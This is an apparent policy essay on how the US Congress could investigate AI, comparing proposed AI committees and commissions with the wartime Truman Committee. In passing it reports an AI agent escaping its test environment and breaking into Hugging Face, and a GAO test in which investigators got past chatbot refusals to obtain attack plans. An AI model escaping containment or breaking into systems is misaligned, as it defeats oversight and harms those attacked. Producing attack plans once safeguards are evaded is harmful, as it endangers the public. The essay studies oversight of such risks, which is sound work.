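The AI Act does not apply to military, defense or national security uses. In the United States, most federal agencies publish a yearly list of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built versions of Claude for American national security agencies and that only people working in classified environments could use them. Outside evaluators without clearances cannot test a system like that where it operates. Even the company that built it may see little of what the agency does with it.

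Congress has better access to secret programs than Truman had. The Defense Department must report its most closely held programs to the defense committees each year. If the secretary of defense waives the full report for an especially sensitive program, the department must still tell the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. That resembles the small, trusted group Patterson recommended in 1945. The department must also report to Congress on its approvals of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

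Such briefings are weak because members often cannot take notes away or consult their own experts. Patterson vouched for the bomb project by naming the scientists and companies behind it, and a senator hearing about a classified AI system may have to rely on similar assurance. In March 1945 James Byrnes, Roosevelt's director of war mobilization, suggested that a few outside scientists review the bomb project, whose cost was nearing $2 billion. Stimson persuaded Roosevelt that the review was unnecessary. For AI, cleared experts who do not work for the program could provide an independent assessment, and the weapons laboratories already have people who might do it.

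### The security argument

Companies and governments have good reason to limit how many people have access to their AI projects. A model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of its safeguards. A rival could learn a lot from training methods, and an evaluator's notes on how a model found a software flaw might help a criminal exploit it. Outsiders also make mistakes, as the UK institute did in its July test of Mythos 5.

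The Manhattan Project offers evidence for both sides of the argument over keeping investigators out of secret projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorized disclosures, so secrets escaped even from a project under military guard. But Stalin knew about the bomb before Truman told him at Potsdam in July 1945. His best sources were scientists working on the project, and keeping senators away from Hanford did not stop them.

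A rough calculation with illustrative figures suggests that the security of outside evaluators matters more than how many of them there are. Suppose 200 people in a company have access to a model's weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking them or being hacked. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 percent a year. Adding ten outside evaluators who are as careful as the staff raises it to 19 percent. If the evaluators are ten times as likely to leak the weights or be hacked, because they work for a small nonprofit with ordinary laptops, it rises to 26 percent.

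Evaluators also seldom need a model's weights. They can run tests on the company's computers, read the records of what its agents did and question the staff without taking anything out of the building. An investigator asking why an agent escaped needs its instructions and logs, which are closer to Engel's table of roads and houses than to the design of the bomb. Testers may need to examine the weights directly for a few questions, such as whether somebody has trained a model to hide an ability. A company could allow that on machines with no outside connection, under the same security rules as its own researchers.

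## Proposals in Congress for an AI investigating committee

By early December 2026 members of Congress had opened several inquiries into AI companies, but no committee had such inquiries as its main job. Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027 and argue that the rapid growth of AI demands action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). At least five Democratic senators want a new committee on AI, but they disagree on what kind. Other people would prefer a commission that includes outsiders, or a technical office that works for Congress.

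### Inquiries under way

Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management, opened his investigation of OpenAI with a letter asking its chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face break-in and "other incidents of AI models going rogue." Senator Chris Van Hollen sent the company his own request for safety information the same day. ABC News reported that OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to its own investigation and the detailed report it had published. Because the senators had only requested information, OpenAI could decide what else to hand over.

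Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship in January, when Republicans become the minority, and he will no longer be able to issue subpoenas alone. The subcommittee is part of the Homeland Security Committee, which Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, will then lead. She could continue the inquiry but is not required to.

Hassan has already asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to find out how people could misuse AI products now on sale. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that in the spring of 2026 GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for plans to attack targets in the United States. Two of the systems planned bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two planned attacks on the electrical grid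 with drones or firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours. In one test the system at first refused to give details about the explosive, but the investigators got around the refusal.

GAO staff then consulted experts and visited sites to check the plans. One plan had roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO still judged the plans viable.

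The test is good evidence that a determined person can get past the safeguards on all four products, and Anthropic did not dispute this in its reply. It is weaker evidence of how much danger the products add, because Mascaro mentions no comparison with what the same investigators could have worked out in 12 hours with a search engine. Each system also seems to have faced only one kind of attack, so the results are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Google answered that GAO had tested earlier models, which is a fair point because the report was published on 18 November, at least five months after the tests. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. A committee could probably check them by getting both sides' records of the conversations.

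GAO did not need permission because anyone can use these products. It could not have done the same with a model that a company had not released, and its right to demand records mostly covers federal agencies. Hassan plans to devote one of her first hearings in January to AI risks.

Congress has gone furthest with Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. Lawmakers want to know whether it complied with American limits on selling them to China. On 23 November the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after an internal investigation, and its board said it had received "input" from senior levels of the government. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), which collects what lawmakers have promised to look into, quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat who is due to become Speaker of the House, promising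 a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

Republicans also objected. Senator John Curtis of Utah asked, "Who in our government weighed in?" Three House Republicans, Rick Crawford, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, said the reinstatement did not resolve the national security questions. Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and acknowledged that smugglers had got Nvidia's powerful chips into China, the Associated Press reported.

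Congress is fairly well equipped to investigate compliance with export limits. The limits are already law, the evidence is mostly sales records and messages, and a senator can question a chief executive about them without a laboratory. Congress is much less well equipped to find out why an AI agent left its test environment.

Data centers are another of the ten subjects into which Hendrix and Jackson sort the planned investigations. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, also wants to combine proposals on their electricity costs, water use and secrecy into one bill. Of the ten subjects, data centers are the closest match to the Army camps that the Truman Committee investigated first, because they are easy to see, neighbors complain about them, and senators can understand their electricity bills. But the Army wasted taxpayers' money on its camps, while companies are mostly spending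 their own on data centers. The public could learn a lot about power and water use from an inquiry into data centers, but almost nothing about whether the AI models running in them are safe.

### The competing designs

*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed the committee on 29 September, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona sent a more detailed proposal to the Senate's two party leaders after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, he asked for a committee with members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power, and a duty to recommend legislation. It would cover national security, jobs, children, privacy, civil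 rights, elections, critical infrastructure and AI's energy use.

Gallego's committee would have a much broader subject than the Truman Committee had. Truman's members looked at shipyards, housing and sugar, but they asked roughly the same question each time, whether the war program was working as it should. Gallego's committee would have to ask different questions about children and the power grid, probably with different staff.

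On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer of New York and Van Hollen, to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep pace with AI. His letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) does not specify how long the committee would last or whether it could issue subpoenas. The next day *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how best to set up guardrails quickly in the new Congress.

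House Democrats have been preparing their own select committee with subpoena power, according to a Politico report summarized in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A House majority can create one without approval from the Senate or the president.

Other proposals would create a joint committee of the House and Senate. In his reply to Hickenlooper, Van Hollen promised a bipartisan joint committee because AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that he wants it to hear from a range of experts and develop legislation, while the existing committees keep overseeing the industry. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal research organization, argues for a temporary joint committee to deal with the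 danger of automated AI research.

The most ambitious proposal came on 7 December from Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that she wants a joint committee modeled on the atomic energy committee of 1946. In the same interview, she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centers and selling powerful chips to China. Slotkin (2026) wrote that the committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry." Committees can't pass laws, but the atomic energy committee could send the same bill to the floor of both houses, which joint committees normally can't do.

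Zoë Baird, who was a senior adviser in President Biden's Commerce Department, would put outsiders on the panel. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a commission of committee leaders from Congress, former officials, people from public interest groups and business (including AI developers), and independent experts. It would have six months to produce a first report on four questions:

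- what the federal government should do about AI, and which abilities it needs to build;
- what developers and the companies that use their models are responsible for, and how to enforce it;
- how developers, agencies and allied governments should share information about risks;
- which international agreements are most urgent, including agreements with China.

Baird would require independent reviewers inside the companies and government safety reviews without waiting for the commission. Her precedents are a commission that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both mostly examined government agencies. A commission on AI would also need to know what happened inside private companies, but Baird does not ask for subpoena power. The Truman Committee distrusted industry executives in government posts and would have disliked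 giving AI developers seats on the commission.

Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, has proposed a smaller commission. According to News From The States, it would mainly research AI and advise lawmakers, receive $2 million a year for five years, and close in 2032. Adjusted for inflation, the Truman Committee spent roughly the same amount each year. If an employee costs $200,000 a year with overhead, the commission's budget would pay for ten people.

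In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. In 2024, a Senate working group used the commission's spending target of at least $32 billion in its own plan. ABC News reports that Congress did little to follow up on the plan.

The last group of proposals would give Congress more technical knowledge but no new investigators. Van Hollen wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from 1972 until Republican leaders ended its funding in 1995. The office had about 140 permanent staff near the end and produced some 750 studies. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could restart it by funding it again. The House voted for $6 million for this in 2019, but the Senate didn't agree.

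### How the designs compare with the Truman Committee

Most of the proposals are short letters or articles, so the comparison depends partly on how similar earlier bodies worked. "Open" means the people proposing the design have not publicly settled the point.

| | Truman Committee | Senate select committee (Gallego) | Joint committee (Slotkin) | Commission (Baird) | Revived technology office (Van Hollen) |
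|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The defense program, leaving out strategy | Nearly every effect of AI | Laws on AI and oversight of the industry | Four questions, mostly about government's role | Studies for Congress |
| Subpoena power | Yes | Yes | Open; the 1946 committee had it | Open; the 11 September commission had it | Its old board had it |
| Technical staff | Almost none | Open | Open | Experts as members | Yes |
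| Access | Plants, records, private testimony from workers | Records and witnesses | Records and witnesses, perhaps secret programs | Probably what companies offer | Probably what companies offer |
| Both parties | Five Democrats and two Republicans at first | Yes, including its leaders | Yes | Yes | Its old board was evenly split |
| Unanimous reports | By custom | Open | Open | Open; the 11 September commission managed it | Not relevant |
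| Power to legislate | No | Recommends bills | Could send bills to both houses | Recommends | No |
| Duration | Seven years, with renewals | Open | Open; the 1946 committee lasted 31 years | First report in six months | Permanent |
| Who must agree | The Senate | The Senate | Both houses, and the president if it takes a law | Both houses and the president | Both houses and the president, through the budget |

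The Senate's standing committees already have subpoena power, so gaining it is a weaker reason to create a new committee than it may seem. Hassan's committee could order OpenAI to produce its records on the Hugging Face break-in in January. A new committee would mostly add time and attention, because its staff would work on nothing else.

A subpoena may also not get Congress the most important evidence. Congress can demand documents and testimony, but no court seems to have decided whether it can make a company let congressional staff run an unreleased model. If a company refused, the Senate could ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Congress can also refer a refusal to the Justice Department for prosecution, but the department might not pursue the case because it answers to President Trump.

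The Truman Committee managed with a staff of young lawyers because it could draw on the technical knowledge of others, such as the inspectors at Lockland and the War Department board that examined the plant. An AI committee could find insiders to testify, though the law protects them unevenly. It would have more trouble finding a department to carry out technical examinations.

The most obvious source of technical help for a committee is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own group of model testers. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, which Democrats plan to investigate over Nvidia's chips. That conflict is the best argument for Van Hollen's technology office, which he wants to keep independent of the executive branch. A new office would need a year or more to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company. Until then, GAO is probably the best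 source of help Congress has, and its test of the four chatbots shows that it can do useful technical work.

The Truman Committee had no power to write laws, but Slotkin's model would give an AI committee that power. The industry would find it harder to ignore a committee that can send a bill to the floor. However, the committee could come to promote the industry, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did with nuclear power. The Truman Committee faced less of this risk because it had no program of its own to defend.

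### Jurisdiction, delay and party

The chairs of existing committees have the most to lose from a new one. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI regulation in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The Banking Committee handles export controls, and Hassan's committee handles homeland security. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee on AI, the Miami Herald reported. A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella that the senator had been working for months with the incoming chairs on an AI agenda.

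Schumer's approach can begin without a vote, but it leaves nobody responsible for the whole subject. The bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which he formed and belonged to, left most of the work to the committees in 2024, with few results. If an AI agent escaped from a test at one company, broke into another and stole data, the incident could concern at least three committees, and each would have a reason to wait for the others.

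Hickenlooper tried to reassure the chairs by writing that a select committee could "complement" their work. The Truman Committee shows that this is possible. It investigated subjects that belonged to the Military and Naval Affairs Committees but couldn't take their bills, so their chairs lost some attention but no formal power. Judged by how much formal power the chairs would lose, Slotkin's committee would meet the most resistance, and Gallego's much less.

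A serious objection to a commission is that it would be slow, while AI companies replace their leading models every few months. If Congress created the commission Baird proposes in January, the first report would arrive in July, and members would then have to write and pass a bill. In her own example, a private task force she helped organize after the 2001 attacks produced a plan within six months, but the official commission needed another twenty months to absorb it, and a law followed after that.

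A committee can work quickly, and the debate over whether to create one may take longer than its investigation. The Senate created Truman's committee less than three weeks after his speech, and the committee published its findings on the Army camps that August. Luján proposed his select committee in September, and the Senate had not created it by early December, although he and his allies were in the minority and could not set the schedule.

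Legislators can also use the wait for a committee as a reason not to pass anything. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported in September that sources saw a bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Less than three weeks later, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled. So the committee proposals did not displace a bill that was about to pass. They might displace one in 2027, when Democrats will control the schedule. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan to introduce a large number of AI bills.

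Secrecy is a related complaint. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object, as they did at the time, that Schumer did much of the Senate's work on AI in 2023 in private meetings. Bernie Sanders also held a closed briefing for lawmakers before the midterms, with speakers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The Truman Committee often heard witnesses in private before its public hearings and reports, so privacy alone can't be the problem. Schumer's meetings gave executives a private audience with senators, but the public got only a general plan at the end.

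The partisan objection is the hardest to answer. In his letter, Hickenlooper recommends his committee partly for "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" and calls the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election. A Republican senator who read that would have little reason to join. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is writing an AI framework for Jeffries through a commission of House Democrats. That is a sensible way for a party to decide what it wants, but it can't produce findings that both parties accept.

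The committee on the 6 January attack on the Capitol is also a recent warning for House Democrats. Republican senators blocked a bill for an independent commission in 2021, so the House set up a select committee instead. The Speaker rejected two of the Republican leader's nominees, the leader withdrew the rest, and only two Republicans served, both critics of Trump. The committee collected a great deal of evidence, but most Republicans ignored its conclusions. In January 2023, by contrast, the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with China, and its Democratic and Republican members have worked together fairly often.

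An even split between the parties does not guarantee agreement either. In 2011 Congress let a joint select committee of six Democrats and six Republicans send both houses a plan for cutting the deficit, which they would have had to vote on without amendments. The members could not agree on one. The parties had fought over taxes and spending for decades, and a committee told to choose between pausing AI and speeding it up might do no better. Members could more easily agree about what an agent did at Hugging Face, because there are records that could show one side to be wrong.

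### What made agreement possible in 1941

The Senate created the Truman Committee without a dissenting vote on 1 March 1941. One week later it passed the Lend-Lease bill, which sent arms to Britain, by 60 votes to 31 after a bitter debate over whether the country was heading into war. Senators who disagreed about the purpose of rearmament could still agree to oversee the spending, because opponents of the war had as much reason as supporters to object to contractors who overcharged.

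Roosevelt also helped, because he preferred an inquiry led by Truman to one led by his critics, and the committee's first budget was too small to seem threatening. The contractors depended on government orders, so it was awkward for them to refuse a senator's questions.

Some of this has an equivalent in 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressing together for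 a vote on their AI bill. Curtiss-Wright never asked for regulation, but leaders of some AI companies are asking for it, as Dario Amodei did in November.

The largest difference is the president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of agreement partly to Trump's opposition to regulation. From January, Democrats will control the committees, and any serious inquiry into chips will lead to his Commerce Department. The five senators who have proposed committees are all Democrats. Slotkin announced hers together with a proposed pause that most Republicans would reject, whereas Truman did not ask senators to vote for his committee and Lend-Lease in one resolution.

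The Truman Committee became much easier to dismiss as political after Republicans won Congress in 1946, though its powers had not changed. Its new chairman, Owen Brewster of Maine, had been one of its first members. The committee investigated Howard Hughes's wartime aircraft contracts, in which one of Roosevelt's sons had played a part. At the hearings in August 1947, Hughes accused Brewster of offering to drop the inquiry if Hughes merged his airline, TWA, with Pan American. Brewster denied it, and newspapers covered the quarrel more than the contracts. The committee still uncovered Bennett Meyers's secret company that autumn, so an inquiry under a divided government can find wrongdoing.

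Democrats may have to work with Republicans to create a select committee. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but opponents can block a resolution creating the committee unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Hawley, Curtis and several others have shown they want answers about AI or Nvidia, though they have not said they want a committee.

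Republicans in 2027 will also face a choice a little like Roosevelt's. Democrats will be able to investigate regardless, because they will chair the standing committees and have subpoena power, but Republicans can influence whether the main inquiry takes place in a committee where they have a vice chairman, a share of the staff and a chance to correct the draft report. Roosevelt accepted Truman's committee because the alternative was worse. Trump might prefer a purely Democratic inquiry, since it would be easier for him to attack.
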